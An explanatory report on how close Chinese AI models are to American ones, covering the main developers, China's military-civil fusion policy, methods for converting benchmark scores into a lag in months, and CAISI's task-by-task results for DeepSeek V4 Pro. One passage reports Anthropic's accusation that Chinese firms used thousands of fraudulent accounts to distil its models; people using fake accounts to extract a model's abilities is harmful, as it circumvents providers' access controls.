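# How close Chinese AI models are to American ones, and what Chinese military contracts with AI firms show

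## The claim that China is a rival frontier developer, and the companies and army it concerns

American officials, technology executives and journalists often describe China as a rival developer of frontier artificial intelligence (AI). They mean that Chinese companies build general-purpose AI models about as capable as the best American ones, or soon will. Many add that these companies, or at least their models, serve China's armed forces. People base major decisions on this description, including which chips American firms may sell to China, how much to spend on data centres, and whether slowing AI development would be too risky. But the description combines several claims, and the evidence for some can be much stronger than for others.

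The models in question are mostly large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text, code and images and can then answer questions, write software or carry out long tasks on a computer. The frontier is the highest level of general capability that any model has reached at a given date. Developers often delay releasing finished models, so claims about the frontier should be clear about whether they include unreleased ones. Outsiders can usually compare only released models.

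A model stores what it has learned in its parameters, also called weights, which are billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts. An open-weight model has parameters that anyone can download and run, with or without the developer's knowledge. A closed model runs only through its developer's service or a licensed host. Compute is the processing capacity available for training and running models, which in practice means specialised chips, above all those of the American company Nvidia. Distillation is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers, which costs far less than developing the same abilities from scratch.

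### The developers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the three American companies competing at the frontier. Others, including xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, also build their own models. In the *Fortune* commentary *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) contrasted this short list with China, where he found dozens of companies producing competitive models, among them the food-delivery firm Meituan and the phone maker Xiaomi. The table below shows where the eight developers that come up most often in the argument about rivalry stood in early December 2026.

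| Developer | Ownership | Latest flagship model or family | Open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Private company that grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer | V4-Pro (August 2026) and the newer, cheaper V4.1-Flash (September 2026) | V4.1-Flash is open |
| Alibaba (Qwen team) | Shares trade in New York and Hong Kong | Qwen4-Max (November 2026) | Closed |
| Moonshot AI | Beijing start-up with Alibaba among its investors | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Open since November |
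| Z.ai, also called Zhipu | Tsinghua University spin-off; shares trade in Hong Kong | GLM-5.4 (November 2026) | Closed for now; weights promised |
| MiniMax | Shares trade in Hong Kong | M4 (December 2026) | Closed for now; weights promised |
| ByteDance (Seed team) | Private company, best known for TikTok | Doubao Seed family | Flagships closed; some smaller models open |
| Tencent | Shares trade in Hong Kong | Hy4 (November 2026) | Open since 20 November |
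| Baidu | Shares trade in New York and Hong Kong | Ernie family | Ernie 5.0 closed; the older Ernie 4.5 open |

None of the eight companies is a state-owned enterprise, but local government funds have invested in Z.ai, and in 2021 a state-backed fund took a 1% stake and a board seat in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary. Such holdings give officials a way to influence a company, but they are not evidence that it sells anything to the army.

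The contrast commentators often draw between open Chinese AI and closed American AI has weakened. Alibaba released the weights of earlier Qwen flagships but not those of Qwen4-Max (Stan, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, 2026). Other companies now sell access first and publish the weights later. Tencent (2026) announced Hy4 on 4 November, said the weights would follow, and released them sixteen days later (TechNode, *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context*, 2026). Moonshot waited a little under two weeks before it put Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). MiniMax plans to release M4's weights within weeks, according to the Chinese technology site ifanr (*新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？*, 2026).

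Z.ai has given no date for publishing the weights of its latest flagship, but Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.4*, quotes its promise to do so after "necessary safety hardening". The previous flagship, *GLM-5.3*, is already on Hugging Face. DeepSeek remains the most permissive of the group. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, notes that V4.1-Flash carries an MIT licence, which allows commercial use. Open weights matter for the military question because a customer who downloads them needs no contract with the company that made the model.

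Any such list goes out of date within weeks. 吕 (2026), in *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出*, reported for the business outlet Yicai that Z.ai's managers expected to launch GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in December. That would make it similar in size to Qwen4-Max (2.4 trillion), M4 (2.74 trillion) and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot's Kimi blog places in the 3-trillion class. Size is a poor guide to capability, however. M4 uses only 66 billion of its parameters for each token, the word fragment a language model handles in one step, and GLM-5.4 runs some of its layers repeatedly to get the effect of a larger model without adding parameters.

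### The army and military-civil fusion

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is China's entire military, including its navy, air force, missile force and newer arms for space, cyber and information networks. It has about two million people on active duty. It answers to the Chinese Communist Party through the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs.

Military-civil fusion is the Chinese policy of drawing civilian firms and universities into military development. Xi made it a national strategy in 2015, and in 2017 the party set up a central commission, with him as chairman, to direct it. The government's national AI plan, published that July, explicitly applied the policy to AI and called for civilian and military researchers to share results and facilities. Chinese leaders have since used the phrase less often and have spoken instead of integrating national strategies and strategic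 capabilities, which has much the same aim.

The policy mainly encourages companies through money, easier licensing and access to tenders. Part of its purpose was to let private companies into a market that state-owned arms makers and secrecy rules had largely closed to them. Some laws add compulsion. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work, and the National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 lets the state requisition civilian resources once it has ordered a mobilisation. American officials cite such provisions when they argue that no Chinese company could refuse the army.

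That may well be right about what the state could demand in a crisis, but it is little evidence of what any company has done. The policy covers firms with many army contracts and firms with none, so citing it gives no reason to put DeepSeek, for example, in either group. That would take a contract, a tender or some other record that names the company. Such records exist for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in the United States, where the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million with each of them in July 2025.

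### Two releases that made the claim prominent

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, a month after Washington introduced its first controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China. At the time, some experts put the American lead at three years or more, according to Chow's (2026) article *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* in the *South China Morning Post*, which Alibaba owns.

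The first public shock came with R1, which DeepSeek's release list dates to 20 January 2025 (DeepSeek, 2025). R1 was a reasoning model, meaning it worked through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek reported mathematics and programming scores close to those of o1, which OpenAI had previewed four months earlier, and released the weights for free. The company had also said that the final training run for V3, the model R1 was built on, cost about $5.6 million. That figure covered only chip rental for the one run, not salaries, research or earlier experiments, but many readers took it for the cost of the whole project. Investors began to ask why American companies were spending so much more, and US technology stocks lost about $1 trillion, according to Gul.

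After that, "DeepSeek moment" became a stock phrase. In June 2026, Shen (2026) used it in *China's Zhipu AI sparks new 'DeepSeek moment' with cost-effective coding model* to describe the release of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the first Chinese model to rank among the top three in the world on a major benchmark.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 caused a larger shock in July 2026. Chow wrote that the American lead had "seemingly" shrunk from months to weeks within a few days, after new models from Moonshot and Alibaba. He was describing how the gap looked to people in Washington at that moment, not measuring it. By his account, they had to decide how tightly to control access to the best American models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models at home, and how to get other countries to adopt American AI.

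Both sides of the dispute over export controls cite Chinese progress. Shortly after R1's release, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that the controls had become more important, since chips would decide whether China could keep up with later models. In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure and said they had spurred Chinese companies to develop their own products. Both men have a commercial interest in the dispute, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia wants to sell them chips.

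In March 2025, OpenAI used R1 to argue for investment. It told the White House that the American lead was narrow and shrinking, and in the same submission asked for help with infrastructure and for the freedom to train on copyrighted works. The claim was used to argue against slowing down before either shock. When an open letter in March 2023 proposed a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, objected that a pause would benefit China. Chinese companies also have reasons to encourage the claim. Z.ai and MiniMax have shareholders to please, and a reputation for matching the Americans attracts customers.

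### Four claims under one name

People who say that China is a rival frontier developer may be making any of four claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

The parity claim is that the best Chinese model is as capable as the best American one. To support it, someone other than the developers would have to run both models on a wide range of tests across many subjects and find no consistent American advantage. The tests would preferably include held-out benchmarks, whose questions are not public and so cannot leak into training. First place on a single leaderboard would be weak evidence of parity.

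Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came close to the leading American models in October 2026. On the day it launched, Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot's own tests showed it roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on its combined index, second to Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53. Willison noted that no model with open weights, or with weights about to be open, had previously scored so well against the frontier. But Anthropic and OpenAI both released new flagships in November.

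The close-follower claim is weaker, requiring only that Chinese models reach each American capability level within about a year. Testing it depends more on dates than on rankings. The lag is the time between a US model reaching a given level and the first Chinese model reaching the same level. A lag that stays under a year at successive levels would support the claim, while one that is well over a year or keeps growing would count against it. Most published estimates put the lag at months, but they are based on released models. If American companies keep their strongest systems in-house for longer than Chinese companies do, the real lag is longer than the estimates.

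The independence claim is that Chinese developers could stay that close without American chips or the outputs of American models. Good evidence for it would be a near-frontier model trained entirely on Chinese chips, with a credible account of where its training data came from. Proof that the leading models rely on Nvidia hardware or large-scale distillation would count against it.

Reports so far are mixed on whether Chinese companies have the chips they need to train frontier models. Gul wrote that Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips. TechNode's *Alibaba uses its own chips to train next-generation Qwen model* (2026) reports that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in November that the next Qwen model is being trained on chips from the group's own subsidiary, but nobody outside can test that model yet. TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token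 context and domestic chip support* (2026) may mean only that the finished model runs on Chinese chips, which is much easier than training one on them. MiniMax also subtitled its M4 announcement "The Intelligence Frontier Under Compute Constraints", which suggests that it has fewer chips than it wants.

Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of distillation, saying they used 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to extract the abilities of its Claude models. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* reports this accusation alongside the view of Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was too good for distillation to explain. Anthropic and OpenAI both compete with Moonshot, and neither statement establishes how much of the Chinese models' ability came from American ones.

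The military claim is that China's leading AI developers supply its armed forces with near-frontier AI. The best evidence would be a contract or delivery record that names both the developer and the model. A procurement notice for a DeepSeek model is weaker evidence, because the supplier may be an integrator, a contractor that builds a working system around someone else's model. An integrator can download DeepSeek's weights without dealing with the company. If a thorough search of contracts found integrators but no leading developers, that would count against the claim but not refute it, because armies keep some purchases secret.

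The Axios article on Kimi K3 shows how easily a writer moves between these claims. It reports that K3 had overtaken Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website or app that users see. The tests were run by Arena, a site where people compare the work of different models and vote for the better. From this result the article concludes that K3 "all but erased the United States' lead in the AI race", which is close to the parity claim and would need tests in many other subjects to support it. The article also turns the reader's attention to national security without adding another test result. Near its start it compares the stakes of the AI race to those of the nuclear bomb, and straight after the coding result it cites a warning from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance about AI that could cripple governments.

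The same Axios article lists DeepSeek V4 among the models that had recently closed the gap and dates its impact to 2025. DeepSeek's release list dates the first preview of V4 to 24 April 2026. Using the Axios date would therefore understate DeepSeek's lag behind American models by more than three months.

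## How to turn test scores into a lead measured in months

Calculating a lag in months requires release dates and a measure of capability that puts American and Chinese models on one scale. The capability measure is much harder to get right. No single test covers everything a general-purpose model does. Tests also stop separating the leading models once they all score very high, such as above 95% on a mathematics contest, and developers move on to harder ones. Two models released a year apart may have few tests in common, and averaging whatever scores exist would mix easy tests with hard ones.

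### One scale from many tests

School examiners use a statistical method called item response theory (IRT) to compare pupils who sat different papers. IRT uses right and wrong answers to estimate pupils' ability and the questions' difficulty together. Pupils are rated highly if they solve questions that most others miss, and a question is rated as hard if even able pupils miss it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, applies the method to AI by treating models as the pupils and benchmark tasks as the questions.

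CAISI (2026) used the simplest form of the method when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. Each model has a capability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability p that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A model whose capability θ equals a task's difficulty δ solves it half the time. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), are e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, δ cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their capabilities. The method therefore assumes that the stronger model's odds are higher by the same factor on every task.

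CAISI fitted this formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It gave equal weight to five domains (cyber security, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a domain. It then expressed the capabilities on a scale like the Elo ratings used to rank chess players. On that scale, a 400-point difference multiplies the odds by ten, and a 200-point difference multiplies them by roughly three.

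V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. The 460-point gap corresponds to an odds ratio of 10^(460/400), or about 14. If GPT-5.5 solves a task 80% of the time, its odds are 4 to 1. V4's odds are a fourteenth of that, about 0.28 to 1, so it should solve the task about 22% of the time. If GPT-5.5 solves an easier task 99% of the time, V4 should solve it about 88% of the time. If GPT-5.5 solves a harder task half the time, V4 should solve it only about 7% of the time. One can therefore learn little from a gap in percentage points without knowing how hard the test was.

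Each of the two scores has a margin of error of 28 points. If the errors are independent, the true gap is probably between 420 and 500 points, and V4's chance of success on the 80% task is probably between 18% and 26%.

The assumption of a constant advantage is a bigger source of uncertainty, and the results do not fit it very well. V4 almost matched GPT-5.5 on three mathematics contests but fell far behind on tests with non-public questions. With results this uneven, the average depends heavily on how the benchmarks are weighted. Among the nine benchmarks that CAISI listed for V4, a single cyber test makes up one domain, while the three mathematics contests share another. Weighting every benchmark equally would probably have made V4 look too strong.

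CAISI is also part of a government with a stake in the answer, and outsiders cannot rerun its non-public tests. But it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own published scores to check that it was running the model properly. These precautions make it hard to dismiss the result as hand-picked.

### Reading the lag across the time axis

On a chart with release dates along the bottom and capability up the side, the gap in points is the vertical distance between two models. The lag in months is the horizontal distance from the Chinese model back to the first American model that scored as well.

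For V4 Pro, that model was GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and DeepSeek published the first preview of V4 on 24 April 2026, eight and a half months later. CAISI puts the lag at about eight months, and found that the American trend line has tended to be ahead of the Chinese one by roughly the same amount. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, V4 was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier, so the choice of tests alone changed the lag by about six months. CAISI's figure deserves more weight, because DeepSeek chose its own benchmarks and CAISI's set included questions that no developer could have trained on.

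Two models rarely have exactly the same score, so an analyst has to choose which American model to match with a Chinese one. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) described the options in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Matching K3 to the nearest American model above it makes the lag too short, and matching it to the nearest one below makes the lag too long. An analyst can instead fit a smooth trend to each country's best models and measure the distance between the lines, which evens out variation between individual releases but is slow to show a real change of pace.

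The same article distinguishes two meanings of "behind". The backward-looking lag is how long ago American models were at the level Chinese models have reached now. The forward-looking lag is how long Chinese models will need to reach the current American level. Almost all published figures are backward-looking, because a forward-looking figure requires a forecast. The two lags can differ. For K3, scaling01 estimated a backward-looking lag of about five months. Looking forward, the Chinese trend line would take until March 2027 to reach the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, launched in April 2026, which is a lag of 11 months.

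### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The most widely quoted lags come from the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), produced by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The ECI also combines many benchmarks with a method based on IRT, but it uses a model's overall score on each benchmark instead of individual questions. For each benchmark, it estimates a difficulty (the capability at which a model would score 50%) and a slope (how sharply scores rise as capability increases). In CAISI's notation, the predicted score is σ(α(θ − δ)), where α is the slope. A benchmark with a steep slope separates models of similar ability well, so it has more influence on their ECI scores.

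Epoch can place models from 2023 and 2026 on one scale because a model does not need to have taken every test. Epoch set the scale by convention, fixing GPT-5 at 150 and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, and every other model is scored relative to those two.

Epoch AI reports that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. The scores behind these figures end in December 2025. The average lag supports the close-follower claim, but the longest lag exceeded the one-year limit.

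For 2026, Epoch AI has published a different comparison, between open-weight and closed models. It found that since January the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points. Readers often treat this as the gap between the two countries, which is a fair approximation for early 2026, when the strongest open-weight models were Chinese and the strongest closed ones American. The approximation would fail if an American company released a better open model, or if Chinese companies kept their best models closed, as Alibaba did with Qwen4-Max. The fall from seven months to four is weak evidence that China is catching up, because the two averages compare different groups of models.

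Epoch's scores for individual models can be used to check CAISI's findings. Kimi K2.6, which came out four days before the V4 preview, had an ECI of 151.6, just above GPT-5's 150. So two organisations with different sets of tests put the best Chinese models of April 2026 close to GPT-5, an American model from the previous August.

The American record in early December 2026 was 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set it in November and that the score was above the earlier trend for reasoning models. The Chinese scores to compare with it are older. K2.6 had the highest Chinese score in Epoch's figures up to May. For Kimi K3, scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5, with a 90% range of 153.9 to 158.2, from the first results that Epoch and Moonshot published. The 155.5 estimate is 18.5 points below the American record,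 but the current gap is probably smaller because Moonshot has since released the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The subtraction is also flawed because Epoch refits the whole scale as it adds results, which changes old scores. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 in the set that ended in December 2025 and 146.5 in the 2026 set, though the model had not changed. Scores from different fits can differ by a point or two for this reason alone.

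A point on the index also doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's office. None of the models, including the two with the highest ECI, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### Why a gap in points does not convert into months

Dividing a score gap by the yearly rate of progress can give a different lag from the one measured using dates. Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, the 8-point gap between open and closed models would equal 8/14 of a year, or about seven months, but Epoch's measured lag for the same models is four months.

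The two answers differ because the frontier rises in steps, whenever a company releases something better, rather than in a straight line. Between August and mid-November 2025, the best American scores stayed close to GPT-5's 150. On 18 November, Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, and Gemini 3 Pro was the first American model above that, so K2.6's lag is five months. Z.ai's GLM-5.1, released two weeks before K2.6, scored 149.9. Its lag is measured from GPT-5 and comes to eight months. The two Chinese models were 1.7 points apart, or about six weeks at the average pace, but their lags differ by three months.

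The vertical gap can also change while the lag stays the same. When K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026, it was 6.1 points behind the best American model, GPT-5.4 Pro. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to 7.8 points. K2.6 still matched the American level of the previous November.

The error becomes large with Fable 5.2. Dividing the 18.5-point gap between it and K3 by 14 points a year gives a lag of about 16 months, which would refute the close-follower claim. But scaling01 estimates that American models passed K3's level in February or March 2026, eight or nine months before Fable 5.2 arrived. The frontier rose much faster than 14 points a year in between, so each month of lag corresponded to more points than usual.

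None of these lags is precise to the month. The confidence interval for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, and a model at the top of that range would have matched GPT-5.5 Pro. The real uncertainty in the lag is smaller, because the intervals of different models largely move up and down together. Even so, a change of a month or two between estimates is not evidence of a trend.

### Gaps in percent

Press reports usually give the American lead as a percentage. The most quoted figure, 2.7%, comes from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual statistical report on the field. It is based on scores from the voting site Arena, where the best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model had 1,464. The difference of 39 points is 2.7% of 1,464.

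Arena's points work like chess ratings, so only the difference between two scores matters. A lead of 39 points means that the American model wins 1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) of comparisons, or about 56%, which is a small but real lead. Expressing the lead as 2.7% is meaningless because the zero of the scale is arbitrary. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points from every model, the scores would be 503 and 464 and the lead would grow to 8.4%, but voters would still prefer the American model about 56% of the time.

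These 39 points are also not comparable to CAISI's 460, although 400 points mean tenfold odds on both scales. Arena measures which answer visitors to its site prefer, while CAISI measures whether a model solves a task. Visitors may see little difference between two answers to an everyday request even when one model is far better at hard engineering work.

Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, has published percentages that appear to show China closing in on the US. According to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), the gap was 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months. By October it was 3%. The percentages come from LiveBench, a public benchmark that scores models on questions with checkable answers. According to 观察者网's *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026), DeepSeek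 V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and the best Anthropic model scored 83.4. The difference is 2.3 points, or 2.8% of the higher score.

LiveBench has a meaningful zero, so this percentage is less arbitrary than Stanford's, but it still shrinks as models approach full marks. If one model scored 98 and another 96, the gap would be only 2%, although the second lost twice as many marks as the first. The effect is modest in DeepSeek's case, since it lost 18.9 marks out of 100, about 14% more than the Anthropic model's 16.6. The result also covers only one benchmark and does not measure time, so a fall from 9% to 3% cannot show how many months China gained.

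Three weeks later a slightly newer build of the same DeepSeek model scored 32 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 58 for the leader. By Bloomberg's method of calculation, that put it 45% behind. LiveBench had ranked the model sixth in the world. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026) notes that Robert Lea, the analyst who wrote the Bloomberg report, warned that such rankings shift. Reports that repeat the 3% figure often leave out his warning. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) opened with the 3% as a "performance gap" and did not name the test. The state-owned paper also quoted Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who put the lag at two to three months, without giving a measurement to support the estimate.

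### The Artificial Analysis index and its versions

Artificial Analysis publishes an index that journalists on both sides of the Pacific cite. It is a weighted average of test results, and the firm chooses the tests and the weights. Since version 5, released on 27 October 2026, knowledge work, coding, science and general ability have each counted for a quarter of the score. Tests whose questions or answers are not public make up 60% of the new version (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

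Claude Opus 5.5 led version 5 with 58 points, GPT-6 Astra scored 57, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46. Opus 5.5 and K3.1 Pro had been 3 points apart in the previous version, 4.3. The gap grew because the new version had fewer public questions and harder tests, including scientific research tasks on which most open-weight models scored under 10%, not because either model had changed.

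Version 5 is better for judging the parity claim because it has more non-public questions and leaves the best models further from the maximum score. But its emphasis on long, difficult tasks is a choice, and someone who wants a model for routine office work might find the smaller gap more realistic.

By early December the gap had widened again, this time because of new models. 虎嗅网's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 first with 65 points and MiniMax M4 twelfth with 47. No Chinese model was in the top ten. Artificial Analysis' own page for MiniMax M4 confirms the score of 47, but the 65 is 虎嗅网's reading of the leaderboard. On these figures the gap grew from 12 points to 18 in about six weeks.

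According to 虎嗅网, the Americans gained 7 points over that time and the Chinese gained 1. Even that point may not reflect a better model, because Artificial Analysis had meanwhile made small revisions and was using version 5.0.2. IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro also scored 47 on that version. M4 had therefore only equalled the best Chinese score. It was still a big step for MiniMax, whose previous model scored only 19.

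The same article from 虎嗅网 contrasts the 18 points with a gap of just 4 in January. That comparison mixes versions. Part of the change comes from stronger American models and part from new tests, and nobody can separate them by subtraction. Three earlier updates from the firm show how easily this goes wrong:

- In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced or upgraded several tests and gave more weight to tasks that a model carries out on its own over many steps.
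- In July, on that version, Artificial Analysis had Kimi K3 within three points of Claude Fable 5. It was the kind of figure that led people in Washington to talk of a lead of weeks.
- In August, Artificial Analysis upgraded the AI models that grade the answers. Scores rose slightly although the models under test were the same. Claude Opus 5 then led with 63, and anyone who set that beside the 58 of its successor, Opus 5.5, in October would conclude that Anthropic's models had got worse.

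The firm launched a separate Progress Index alongside version 5 for comparisons over time. It tracks capability on one continuous scale, much as the ECI does. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro matched a closed American model on that index within 93 days. The same model can be both 12 points behind the leader and three months behind an earlier American model.

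The choice of index matters as much here as it did with DeepSeek's own tests. For Kimi K3 in July, scaling01 calculated a lag of about one and a half months on the Artificial Analysis index of the time and four to five months on the ECI. The article attributes the difference partly to the weights, since 58% of the weight in that version of the Artificial Analysis index went to coding and to tasks that models carry out on their own, where K3 was strong. An IRT-based index such as the ECI depends less on anyone's choice of weights, which is a reason to prefer the longer estimate. But scaling01's ECI estimate used only a handful of benchmarks.

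### What release dates leave out

All these lags run from one public release to another, so they come out too short if American companies hold finished models back for longer than Chinese ones do:

true lag = measured lag + American delay − Chinese delay.

Only the difference between the two sides' delays affects the measured lag. If both sides waited three months, the measured lag would be right. If American companies waited three and a half months and Chinese companies one, a measured lag of five months would mean a true lag of seven and a half.

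Mythos Preview gives an idea of how long American companies use a model internally before the public gets one as capable. Anthropic's employees could use a version of it from 24 February 2026, and Anthropic launched it on 7 April through its Glasswing project, without a general release. The public got a model of about the same level, Fable 5, around 9 June, three and a half months after the internal version. scaling01 estimated the ECI of Mythos Preview at 161, close to Fable 5's actual score of 160. If a Chinese model reaches that level in March 2027, as scaling01 projects from its trend line, the lag will be about nine months from Fable 5's release, 11 months from the April launch and just over 12 months from the start of internal use in February. At this level, whether the close-follower claim holds could depend on which date is used.

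The February date may be too early, because Anthropic's staff may have had a weaker version than the one it later launched. The delay between training and release in China is a larger unknown, because Chinese companies also test their models before release and outsiders rarely learn when training finished. scaling01 supposes that American companies test more thoroughly for safety, which could delay their releases by about another month. scaling01 also suspects that in mid-2026 American companies were holding models back because the legal position on dangerous cyber and weapons-related abilities was unclear. Both guesses are plausible and suggest that published lags are more likely to be too short than too long, but they do not support any particular correction.

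The timing of releases also distorts the lag. Analysts tend to measure it on the day a Chinese flagship model comes out, when it is shortest. China's best score then stays the same until a stronger Chinese model is released, so the lag grows by a day every day. K3 was about five months behind at launch. If no stronger Chinese model had followed, the lag would have been eight or nine months by the time Fable 5.2 came out. An average over a whole period, such as Epoch's, is less affected by this than a headline figure from launch week.

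A model released first as a preview has more than one possible date. CAISI tested the April preview of V4, so the eight-month gap it estimated should be measured to April. A calculation that uses the August date of the later V4-Pro must also use the August model's scores.

| Measure | Date | Gap | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's IRT score, GPT-5.5 v DeepSeek V4 Pro | April–May 2026 | 460 points; lag of about 8 months | Depends on equal weights for five domains; some tests are non-public |
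| ECI, American v Chinese models (Epoch AI) | 2023 to late 2025 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 | Leaves out the models of 2026 |
| ECI, closed v open-weight models (Epoch AI) | Early 2026 | 8 points; 4 months on average | Open does not always mean Chinese |
| ECI estimate for Kimi K3 (scaling01) | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months; 6.1 by trend lines | Preliminary, from few benchmarks |
| Arena scores in Stanford's AI Index | Early 2026 | 39 points, or 56% of comparisons won; reported as 2.7% | Measures voters' preferences; the percentage depends on an arbitrary zero |
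| LiveBench scores from Bloomberg Intelligence (观察者网) | October 2026 | 2.3 points; reported as 3% | One benchmark, with no dates |
| Artificial Analysis index, version 5 (Artificial Analysis) | 27 October 2026 | 12 points | The firm sets the weights; not comparable with earlier versions |
| Artificial Analysis index, version 5.0.2 (虎嗅网) | Early December 2026 | 18 points | The American score comes from a press report; points do not convert into months |
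| Artificial Analysis Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro (EconoTimes) | December 2026 | 93 days | Matches one earlier American model, not the current leader |

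## What testing shows task by task, and at what price

Chinese models lag American ones on average, but the size of the gap varies greatly by task. The best Chinese models score within a few points of the best American ones on mathematics contests and science questions. They are much further behind on tasks that require rewriting a whole program or working through a long series of steps in which one mistake can spoil the result.

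### DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine tests

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, reports results separately for nine tests, two of them held-out. CAISI itself ran the model on Nvidia chips in the cloud, using DeepSeek's recommended settings. In the agent tests, where models use software tools over many steps, every model had the same tools and the same token limit.

| Test | Task | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
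|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics contest | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics contest | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics contest | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Advanced science questions | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad and PhD-level science problems | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
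| PortBench (held-out) | Rewriting a program in another language | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (held-out) | Abstract reasoning puzzles | 79% | 63% | No result | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hard cyber security challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |

CAISI's table has only three figures for ARC-AGI-2 because technical problems spoiled GPT-5.4 mini's run, so the 63% is Opus 4.6's score.

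V4's high scores in the three mathematics contests don't show that it matches GPT-5.5 at mathematics. GPT-5.4 mini, a small, cheap American model, also scored at least 90% in all three, although its overall rating was more than 500 points below GPT-5.5's. On GPQA, V4 got two and a half times as many questions wrong as GPT-5.5.

OpenAI's FrontierScience is better evidence of V4's strength in science, because no model scored above 79%. V4 scored five points below GPT-5.5 and two above Opus 4.6.

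V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 points on PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and the cyber test. One possible explanation is that DeepSeek had trained on the public tests, which would have inflated V4's scores on the others. The software results give a rough check, because SWE-Bench is public and PortBench is held-out. Between SWE-Bench and PortBench, V4's score fell by 30 points, GPT-5.4 mini's by 32 and GPT-5.5's by only three. The simplest explanation is that PortBench is harder and weaker models lose more on it, whatever country they come from. Training on public tests also would not easily explain why V4's largest deficit was on the cyber test, which CAISI does not count as held-out.

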